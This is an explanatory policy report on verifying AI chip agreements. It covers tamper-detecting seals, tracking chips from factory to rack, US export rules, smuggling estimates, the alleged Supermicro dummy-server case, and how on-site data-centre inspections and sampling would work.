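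*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an ordinary desktop computer. The researchers placed two antennas inside the case and recorded how radio waves travelled from one to the other, as a reference. An object pushed into the case disturbs the waves, so a later measurement differs from the reference. They also installed a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch between two settings. Changing the settings alters the radio pattern and makes it harder for an attacker to imitate an undisturbed case.

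A robot then inserted a needle 0.3 mm wide to a depth of 20 mm through 250 holes in the lid. With a 7 GHz band of radio frequencies, the system detected every insertion. A band that wide may interfere with licensed radio services, so the team also tried 20 MHz, and at one frequency the system missed 77% of the insertions. The reflectors reduced the misses, but the computer's fan caused another problem because its blades also disturb the waves.

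| Fan test, 20 MHz band | Needles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random reflector settings, fan off | 24% | 0% |
| Same settings and alarm threshold, fan on | 7% | 83% |
| Random settings, threshold raised for the fan | 77% | 0% |
| Optimised settings, original threshold, fan on | 20% | 2.4% |
| Optimised settings, threshold raised for the fan | 23% | 0% |

The optimised settings made the fan manageable, but a miss rate above 20% is poor for a device that protects a key. False alarms are a more serious obstacle at scale. If each of 25,000 trays checked itself once an hour with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the site would average 600 false alarms an hour. To average no more than one a day, it would need a rate of at most 1 in 600,000.

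The experiment was far too small to measure a rate that low. The researchers set each threshold at the largest disturbance they saw in an untouched case, so that case could not trigger an alarm, which partly explains the zeros in the table. The measuring instrument sat outside the computer, and the effects of ageing, humidity and temperature were left for later work. The prototype does show how much an ordinary fan can matter, and a liquid-cooled AI tray would have pumps or flowing coolant and much more heat. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain that recent research on defences rarely discusses implementation errors.

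### Repairs at a site with 100,000 GPUs

Technicians open servers to replace parts that fail, and each opening breaks a seal. Meta has published figures that give an idea of how often this might happen. Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 H100 GPUs. They attributed about 78% of these, or 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have

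327 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × 100,000 ≈ 37 faults a day.

Some faults disappear after a restart, so technicians would not open a tray for every fault. Opening trays only for the 148 interruptions that Meta attributed to a faulty GPU would mean 17 openings a day. The true figure could also be higher, because Meta counted only the faults that interrupted its training job, and the newer racks have liquid cooling that can leak. At 37 openings a day, the choice between sealing trays and sealing racks makes a large difference.

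| | Tray seals | Rack seals |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs behind each seal | 4 | 72 |
| Seals at the site | 25,000 | about 1,400 |
| Average time between openings of one unit | 22 months | 38 days |
| GPUs whose sealing record lapses each day | about 150 | about 2,700 |

Resealing a tray would require at least one inspector and a technician from the host to handle the equipment. The inspector would check the old seal before the technician removed it, watch and check the repair, and repeat the binding procedure for any new chip. An inspectorate might send two inspectors to reduce the risk of mistakes or bribery. If each repair took two inspectors an hour, 37 repairs a day would take 74 working hours. If each inspector did six hours of this work per shift, about 12 would have to be on duty every day of the year, which would require a staff of about 20. Twelve is almost a third of the number of people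 the IAEA had in the field worldwide on an average day in 2023.

Sealed spares would make the schedule easier. Inspectors could examine and seal a stock of spare trays in advance, and a technician could then replace a failed tray at any hour without opening either one. The failed tray would wait in a locked store until the next repair session. With weekly sessions, about 260 trays would accumulate, or 1% of the site's total. Inspectors would not need to be on call at night, but the hours of work would remain, so the inspectorate would need a faster way to examine each tray. It would be simpler still to seal each tray to its rack with an electronic seal that logs every removal, and compare the log with the owner's maintenance records. MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening*, a guide from a US non-profit, already advises owners to keep such records.

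Owners could also install spare chips at the start and leave failed ones in place, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this would be easier in the NVL72, where central switches connect the GPUs, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid. At Meta's rate of faulty GPUs, a group of 72 would lose between four and five a year. It would need eight spares, or 11% more GPUs, for a 95% chance of lasting the year without a replacement. Technicians would still have to open the rack when a switch, pump or network card failed.

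An owner could also fake a fault to get an accepted reason to open a tray of its choosing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists faked failures as a possible, though slow, way to smuggle information past its monitoring device. Inspectors could discourage both uses of faked faults by keeping the parts that technicians remove and testing a random few for the reported fault.

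## How could chips be followed from factory to rack?

By the time an inspector seals a server tray, several companies, often in different countries, have handled the chips inside, and any of them could have swapped or altered one. The chain of custody therefore has to begin at the factory.

### From wafer to scrap

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds dozens of copies of an AI chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Test machines probe each copy and record its position on the wafer and whether it works. A packaging plant then joins each working chip to stacks of memory from other manufacturers. One of these two plants usually writes the identity key into the chip's fuses during testing. Other companies mount the packages on boards, build the boards into servers and ship them, sometimes through distributors. A server may wait in a warehouse before installation,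 and may later go back for repair or to a second owner before being scrapped.

| Step | What could go wrong | Record or tag that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Extra wafers outside the order, or a changed circuit | Count of wafers started and finished; only an examination of the chip could show a changed circuit |
| Testing and key installation | Working chips written off as rejects, or a copied key | Test result and fate of every chip on the wafer; no record shows a copied key |
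| Packaging with memory | Unrecorded packages, or an added part | Memory stacks used, matched with packages finished; X-rays of a sample |
| Board assembly | An extra component, or a package from another source | Photographs of the board; its serial number paired with the chip's public key |
| Server assembly | Altered firmware, or the wrong boards | The assembler's signed list of the public keys in each server |
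| Shipping | Diversion to another buyer, or substitution on the way | Numbered seals on crates, and a signed receipt at each handover |
| Storage | Dummies in place of servers, or private access to extract keys | Seals on crates, cameras and surprise counts |
| Installation | A server in a building other than the declared one | The inspector's record of keys, rack and slot |
| Repair | A working chip reported as dead and kept | The public key of each returned chip, matched with that of its replacement |
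| Disposal | A "scrapped" chip that goes on working elsewhere | Destruction in front of a witness, and removal of the key from the list |

Accounting is easiest at the start, because chips on a wafer can be counted. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 1,000 wafers would yield 60,000. Suppose 42,000 pass their tests. The inspector has to account for the 18,000 rejects too, because manufacturers can switch off the faulty parts of a chip and use the rest. If the records show that only 17,400 were destroyed, 600 are missing. Measurement error could explain a small gap at a uranium plant, where material is weighed, but it can't explain missing chips, which are counted.

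After packaging, the reliability of the records depends on how they identify each chip. Someone can move a sticker from one server to another. The chip's public key is a better identifier, because anyone who can power up the server can check it by sending the chip a fresh challenge. NVIDIA could attach a list of these keys to each order.

A chip can't respond to an attestation challenge while it is in a crate, so tracking it in transit still depends on seals and receipts. Small gaps in the records add up. If each chip changes hands eight times and the paperwork is complete for 99% of chips at each handover, about 92% (0.99⁸) arrive with an unbroken record. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, about 7,700 would lack one. The inspectorate would have to leave those chips off its trusted list or accept some that it cannot vouch for.

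### When the change comes before the seal

Suppose a server arrives at a data centre on 5 January and an inspector first seals it on 2 March. If the owner extracted a key during those eight weeks, every later check would still pass, and the seal would make the compromised chip more credible.

One remedy is to seal the crates at the server factory and open them only in front of an inspector. If the assembler shipped complete racks, each sealed crate would hold 72 GPUs. Inspectors could also choose at random, shortly before shipment, which finished servers go to the inspected site. An accomplice in the factory would then not know which chips to alter and would have to alter many, so examining a few would be more likely to expose the scheme.

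Both remedies require access to the factory. A government that makes its own AI chips could refuse that access or pressure the staff, and its rival would have little reason to trust any record the factory produced.

### Comparing chips with a trusted reference

An inspectorate could look for earlier tampering by comparing chips from the data centre with reference chips. It would draw the references from stock that the host could not influence and keep them under its own seals. It would then pick chips at random after they reached the host's site and send them to a laboratory in sealed containers, so that nobody could replace them on the way.

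The laboratory could start with tests that leave the chip working. X-rays show the arrangement of the silicon, memory and solder joints inside the package. Staff could also run the same program on both chips and compare their speed and power use. An added circuit might change these readings, but two unaltered chips also differ slightly, so a small alteration could go unnoticed.

Destructive examination reveals more. Technicians remove the packaging, grind the chip away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with those of a reference. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so they would probably concentrate on a few regions, such as the security processors and the circuits around the key fuses. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors have to judge the chips still in use from the result.

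The sampling formula that the IAEA uses for stored fuel gives the number of chips to sample from 100,000 for a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The costs assume $30,000 per chip and leave out the laboratory's work.

| Altered chips at the site | Chips to examine | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 | about 300 | $9 million |
| 100 | about 2,950 | $89 million |

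The method is an affordable way to detect large-scale cheating. If an owner altered 5,000 chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration, and a cleanly copied key may leave no trace. If someone at the factory recorded the key before the test machine burned it into the fuses, the chip is physically identical to one whose key was never copied.

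Changes during fabrication are harder still to detect. If the foundry altered every chip, the references contain the same alteration and match, so comparison with a reference mainly detects tampering that affected only some chips. The laboratory could instead compare the chip with the design files, but Baker and colleagues called this an unsolved research problem. It would also have to trust whoever supplied the files, since the designer may have put the weakness there. Some changes barely appear in ordinary images. For example, a foundry can alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its doping, the trace impurities in the silicon, while leaving the wiring above it as designed.

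### What American rules require

No government tracks individual AI chips through all these steps. The closest equivalent is US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces to keep advanced chips out of China and other restricted countries. BIS can send officials to check on a foreign buyer before a shipment, or afterwards to see whether the goods are there. These end-use checks reach only some buyers. The think tank CNAS (2025) called the agency under-resourced and noted that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew.

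The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The resulting records help to establish who designed a chip and what it is for, but they do not track its location after it leaves the plant.

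BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a trusted-buyer scheme for data centres. Approved sites abroad could receive restricted chips without a licence for each shipment, in return for advance vetting, reporting and on-site reviews. BIS removed the scheme in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firms Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

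The November rule mainly concerns remote use. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using chips in third countries to avoid the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold is about the power of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still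 revise the rule.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet a reporting requirement, which Katten describes as monthly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide that information as a warning sign. A data centre may need a new authorisation for chips already installed if it starts serving restricted customers.

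These records would help an inspector learn who uses a data centre, but they do not show whether a particular chip is still in its rack. The Chip Security Act, which Congress has been considering since May 2025, addresses that question. A House committee's March 2026 version would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported AI chips within a year of the bill becoming law. One permitted mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists written statements from companies and location signals from the chips as alternatives.

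The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

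Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but IAEA and New START inspectors did rely on surprise or short notice. The department would also choose among the mechanisms, so the law might not lead to any site visits. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

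| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could show an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | In force | Whether a buyer has the goods on the day of the visit |
| Due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers | In force since 2025, tightened in November 2026 | Who designed a chip, and its presumed purpose |
| Trusted-buyer scheme for data centres | Rescinded in November 2026 | Nothing now |
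| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026, open to comment | Who uses a data centre's computing power |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, not law | Location or stock, depending on the mechanism |

### How many chips have gone missing

American export controls have tested custody by paperwork on a large scale. An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found limited smuggling and warned that it could grow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

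Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

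The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists found about a quarter of all smuggling, by analogy with crimes such as tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a range of 10% to 80% for this share, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly similar, but they are weak support because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's dealer model also draws on the CNAS work.

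Mismatched trade records have revealed some suspected diversion. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices may classify goods differently, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

A similar comparison raised questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch cites, the company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs since 2023, but NVIDIA found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. As in nuclear material accountancy, the shortfall did not prove diversion, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were smuggled.

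A site visit may not prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by NVIDIA, yet Epoch includes the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers reportedly diverted and resold.

A custody record would also be starting late. Epoch puts the median of its estimate at roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nobody outside the industry watched those chips leave the factory, so a new scheme would have to include them with unknown histories or wait for their owners to retire them.

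### The dummy servers

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting AI servers to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Police had arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The allegations that follow are the prosecutors' and have not been proven in court.

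Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They say most of the servers went on to China through brokers, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch, the company did not have room to store or use what it was buying. Epoch puts the total at about 80,000 chips. At 700 to 1,000 W each, they would draw 56 to 80 MW before cooling, so an inspector who compared the orders with the buyer's electricity supply could have seen the problem without opening a crate.

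When Supermicro's compliance staff and American officials wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly had dummies set up at the company's premises and in a warehouse. Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech* reports that surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. The dummies allegedly fooled more than one visitor. Prosecutors say the group used them again before a Commerce Department check, which Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts that the inspector did not see the real servers because they were already in China. During another inspection, a Supermicro auditor who should have been on site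 was being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

The methods were crude compared with those of a hostile owner who extracts keys from a chip. Nobody had to open a chip or forge a signature, because the methods relied on inspectors accepting the sticker as proof of what was in the box.

### Challenging the chip instead of reading the label

An inspector could have detected the dummies by switching on a few servers and sending their GPUs a fresh random number. A dummy has no identity key, so it cannot produce a valid reply. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, testing ten chosen at random would give a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If one server in 20 was a dummy, testing 59 would give a 95% chance.

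The inspector, not the host, has to choose the servers and compare each reply with the list of keys in the order. The list would force a host that had sold its servers to bring back those same servers, rather than borrow other genuine ones for the day. Each server also has to be off the network, as it does when an inspector first records its keys, or the missing chip in China could answer for it. Servers in storage are awkward to test because they have no power or cooling, which may be one reason inspectors settle for labels. An inspectorate could ask the host for a powered test bench, or decline to count a server until it is running in a rack.

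On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA will use the software to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and will also visit customers' sites after delivery. The requirement is company policy, and NVIDIA has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

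NVIDIA says its GPU fleet software runs as an agent on each server. The owner therefore controls the machine that sends the reports. The GPU's signed replies are harder to fake than the agent's other data, but the software collects them only from the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, from the generation before Blackwell. An inspector could still get a signed reply from an H100 through the procedure NVIDIA built for cloud customers, but would have to issue the challenge on site.

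## What would an inspection of an AI data centre involve?

Export officials already check on some buyers of AI chips, but no treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a country's data centres and compare the chips there with what the country has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how such inspections could work, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. Baker wanted to show that reliable checks were feasible and did not recommend the scheme as policy. Scher and Thiergart outlined a similar system in 2024.

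### What the host declares

In Baker's hypothetical agreement, each country reports the location, specifications and unique identifiers of its advanced AI chips to an international organisation. A country may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A data-centre chip found anywhere else is a violation, so inspectors do not have to prove what it was computing.

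Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs in about 1,400 racks. Its operator would declare the public key, rack and slot of each GPU, and the capacity of the power and cooling systems. Baker also suggests declaring the function of each room, so that the operator would have to explain a GPU found in a room marked as an office.

The inventory changes daily as technicians replace parts, so an operator could explain a missing chip by claiming to have shipped it out the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum time between receiving and shipping it. He compares this to the IAEA's mailbox declarations, which operators file before they know whether inspectors will come.

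### Arrival

Baker recommends random timing and short notice, but doesn't say how many hours. The right notice period depends on how fast a host could swap its hardware. If one technician could replace a tray in 15 minutes, ten technicians with a day's warning could replace 960 trays, which hold 3,840 GPUs. With an hour's warning, they could replace 40 trays. New START inspectors named the base only after landing, and the same method would suit a country with dozens of data centres. If a company has only one, any notice reveals which site will be inspected.

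Short notice makes only the physical checks harder to evade, because an operator can stop a forbidden program in seconds. Inspectors have to get evidence of past computation from records or from monitoring devices installed beforehand.

Once the inspectors name the site, the host stops moving equipment. Baker would post inspectors at the building's exits and at the doors of unchecked rooms, so that nobody can move chips from room to room ahead of the inspection. Unlike a missile, which needs a large vehicle, a server tray fits on a trolley and a GPU fits in a bag, so the inspectors need the right to check staff, bags and rubbish. A large building could have so many doors that watching them would take more people than checking the chips.

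### Checking the declared chips

The inspectors then draw a random sample of identifiers from the declared list. Neither side should be able to influence the draw, since the host may fear that inspectors will target a particular customer's machines. The two sides could each write down a secret number, reveal the numbers at the same time, and feed their sum into a selection program that both have examined.

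An escort takes the inspectors to the rack and slot of each chosen chip. The GPU is under a cold plate in a closed tray, so they cannot read a label on it and instead identify it by the tray's seal and the chip's reply to a challenge. They check the seal, then repeat the offline challenge they ran when they first recorded the tray's keys. The chip must sign its reply with the declared key.

The challenge would almost always expose a dummy or missing chip, but it would not expose a copied key, so inspectors would rely on the seal for that. Baker lists secure, affordable methods for checking hardware during a visit as one of two main preparations for an agreement, so his scheme assumes a test that did not exist in 2023.

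### Looking for undeclared chips

Checking a sample from the declared list can reveal missing chips but not undeclared ones, so inspectors also choose machines on the floor and look them up in the list. Baker proposes that they count the chips in the server rooms as well. At ten seconds a rack, one person could count 1,400 racks in about four hours, but could miss extra GPUs inside servers that look like ordinary ones.

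For rooms that supposedly contain no chips, Baker proposes a visual search, instruments that detect chips, and cameras that stay after the visit. Inspectors would look for secret rooms by comparing the building with its plans. Satellite images could show undeclared construction, and on-site microphones could pick up the noise.

Power and cooling provide a cruder check on the number of GPUs. At 1,200 W each, 100,000 GPUs draw up to 120 MW, excluding other equipment. Another 20,000 undeclared GPUs would add up to 24 MW, which the operator would struggle to explain. But 1,000 would add at most 1.2 MW, and the site's consumption could change by more than that when a large job stops. Inspectors can also compare the capacity of the transformers and chillers with the declared equipment. A surplus is only a reason to ask questions, because operators install spare capacity for breakdowns and growth.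 Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could show what kind of work the chips are doing if the opponent is a state.

None of these checks would find a separate secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart think a search could find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but smaller ones would be easy to hide among other computers. Baker relies on intelligence tips, satellite images and the right to demand a visit to a suspicious location.

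### How many chips to check

To find at least one altered chip with probability p, inspectors need

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

checks, where N is the number of chips and M the number altered. Each random check misses the altered chips with probability 1 − M/N, so n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives the formula. Baker, who adapted it from an earlier one by the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit, also multiplies by the number of times a year that inspectors have to repeat the exercise.

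If an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips, checking 230 at random gives a 90% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the effective share of altered chips falls from 1% to 0.5%, and they need 460 checks for the same chance of finding one. Extra checks make up only for chance misses, such as an inspector overlooking a scratch. They don't help if the test cannot detect a certain kind of tampering at all.

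| Altered chips among 100,000 | Checks for a 90% chance, if each check is reliable | Checks if each works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 100 | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |
| 10 | about 23,000 | about 46,000 |

Inspectors need about ten times as many checks for every tenfold drop in the number of altered chips. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks because it allows the same chip to be picked twice. For ten altered chips, sampling without repeats would still take about 20,600 checks, a fifth of the chips at the site. The parties therefore have to decide how many altered chips would matter. Ten altered GPUs would contribute almost nothing to training a leading model, so inspectors could reasonably ignore that risk.

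The checks also have to be independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. If the 1,000 altered GPUs fill 14 racks, inspectors who save time by testing all 288 GPUs in four randomly chosen racks have only about a 4% chance of finding an altered one. Drawing 288 chips one by one at random from the whole site would raise the chance to 94%.

An owner with several sites could also spread the altered GPUs among them. If each of ten sites had 100 altered GPUs, checking 230 GPUs at one site would have only a 21% chance of finding any. Inspectors would need to check 230 GPUs at each of the ten sites to bring the chance back to 90%.

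### When a seal is broken or a challenge fails

Honest sites will have broken seals too. If 1% of seals break by accident between visits, inspectors who check 230 trays will find about two broken ones. If the owner had also opened 1% of the trays without repairing the seals, they would find between four and five on average. But they would also find five or more at an honest site on about one visit in 12, so they can't rely on the number alone and have to explain each broken seal.

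| Cause | What inspectors might find with a broken seal | What they might find with a failed challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Repair error | A repair that the operator reported before the visit | Unapproved firmware, and a pass once the approved version is loaded |
| Malfunction | Similar damage on other seals of the same age or batch | A fault that also appears in the manufacturer's own tests |
| Cheating | An opening with no record, or a gap in the camera recordings | A reply from another chip's key, or added wiring |

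An agreement could set out the steps in advance:

1. The host leaves the tray as it is. Both sides photograph it, and an inspector stays with it or puts on a temporary seal.
2. The inspectors repeat the check with a second seal reader or a new random number. They also try the equipment on a tray that has already passed.
3. They compare maintenance reports, door records and camera recordings. Reports that reached the inspectorate before the visit count for more than papers the host produces afterwards.
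4. Both sides open the tray together and compare it with an approved example. If the cause is still unclear, the chip goes to a laboratory in a sealed container.
5. The inspectors draw more trays, some at random and some that the same technicians handled.
6. By a fixed deadline, they report the case to a joint commission as explained, unexplained or a violation.

The second and fourth steps would have cleared the owners of H100s that failed attestation after a legitimate memory repair.

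These steps should start automatically, because asking for them one at a time can sound like an accusation. Under its basic agreements, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers its other evidence insufficient. Baker found that it rarely does so, because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Even plain requests for an explanation have been useful. Syria said certain material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran told the IAEA that nothing had happened at one location, but satellite images contradicted this.

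Some broken seals will stay unexplained, and the chips involved should come off the trusted list whatever the likely cause. The number of unexplained breaks also needs a limit, because a host could otherwise break enough seals on purpose to hide a violation and blame clumsy technicians. A host that exceeded the limit might have to switch off the affected trays until inspectors had examined them.

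### Would inspections deter cheating?

A rational cheater compares the likely gain with the likely punishment. Let G be the gain from successful cheating, L the penalty and p the chance of detection. If detection cancels the gain, cheating is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the cheater keeps the gain even after detection, cheating is worthwhile whenever G > p × L, where G is the gain, p is the probability of detection and L is the loss if caught. This case is realistic for AI, because a developer could copy a finished model to another country before anyone found the altered chips.

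| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 times the gain | 1.1 times the gain |
| 50% | equal to the gain | twice the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain | 5 times the gain |

If inspectors visit one site in four each year and have a 90% chance of finding altered chips during a visit, their chance of catching an owner who has them is about 22% a year. A three-month training run could also end before they arrive. Visiting more sites may therefore deter owners better than checking more chips at each one.

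Baker argues that weak verification fails to deter violations, makes each side more tempted to break the rules first for fear that the other will, and leaves each side less able to stop a violation in time. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to spend billions of dollars on evading checks if the gain is large enough. They want verification to make violations harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

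A regulator can fine a company or take away its chips, but rival powers have fewer ways to punish each other, and the main one is to abandon the agreement. If abandoning it would leave the honest side no better off, the other side may doubt the threat. Punishing accidents also weakens deterrence, because an honest owner who expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating.

### What inspections would cost

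Baker compared the cost of inspecting data centres with that of the IAEA's work in three ways, and warned that the estimates were extremely rough. The first was the number of visits. The IAEA was making about 2,900 a year, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some of those contained AI chips.

The second was the number of items examined. Baker estimated that the IAEA examined about 165,000 a year: 25,000 seals and an assumed 140,000 other items. For AI, he assumed 2.5 billion chips worldwide, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. A 90% chance of detection would then take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year.

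The third measure was lost output. Baker assumed that inspections stop each nuclear plant for two days a year, which loses about 0.002% of gross world product. For AI chips, he assumed that each check would idle 100 chips for a day. Even if AI chips produced the whole world's output, the loss would be 0.006%. On all three measures, he judged that inspecting AI chips would be less than ten times as burdensome as the IAEA's inspections, and possibly less burdensome than them.

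The stock of chips is still far below Baker's assumption. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and probably fewer physical chips, because a newer chip can count as several H100s.

| Chips needed for a violation | Yearly checks with Baker's 2.5 billion chips | Yearly checks with 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | about 510 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | about 5,100 |
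| 1,000 | 5.8 million | about 51,000 |

These figures assume that a violation takes a year. If it took a month, inspectors would need 12 rounds a year, and the 5,100 checks would become about 61,000. That is still well below the number of items Baker attributed to the IAEA.

The number of sites is harder to manage. If the 22 million chips were all in data centres of 100,000, there would be 220 sites, and quarterly visits would mean 880 inspections a year. If they were in data centres of 5,000, there would be 4,400 sites and 17,600 inspections a year, more than five times the IAEA's field verifications in 2023. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart favour moving AI chips into fewer data centres. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

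Baker's figures also leave out the work of maintaining seals. Sealing every four-GPU tray in the world would take 5.5 million seals. If each 100,000 GPUs needed about 20 inspectors to keep up with repairs, the world would need about 4,400 inspectors. The IAEA's entire safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023. Inspectors would probably have to seal only the largest sites, or rely on sealed spares and electronic logs.

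The computing time lost to an inspection looks tolerable. A random sample of 230 chips would be spread over about 210 racks, and stopping each rack for an hour would lose about 15,000 GPU-hours. If each check left 100 chips idle, as Baker assumes, the loss would be about 550,000 GPU-hours. In the worst case, a single training job would be using the whole site, and stopping it for ten hours would lose a million GPU-hours, or about 0.1% of the site's annual capacity.

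### Protecting model weights and customer data

A company's most valuable secret in a data centre is usually its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Cloud providers also hold their customers' data and may have promised not to let outsiders near it.

Governments similarly feared that IAEA nuclear inspectors would spy for foreign industry, but they still accepted cameras and visitors close to secret centrifuge designs. Baker lists the precautions that made this possible, including escorts and equipment checks like those under New START, and cameras that did not transmit live pictures. An IAEA report cited by Baker said there had been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. This is the agency's own account, and it would not include undetected spying.

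Inspectors can check chips without logging in to the owner's systems, which limits what an inspection can reveal. The random number in a challenge can be 128 bits long, or 32 hexadecimal characters, so an inspector could write it on paper for the host's technician to type in. The chip's reply is a small signed file, which the host could read before handing it over. If the host changed anything in the file, the signature would no longer match.

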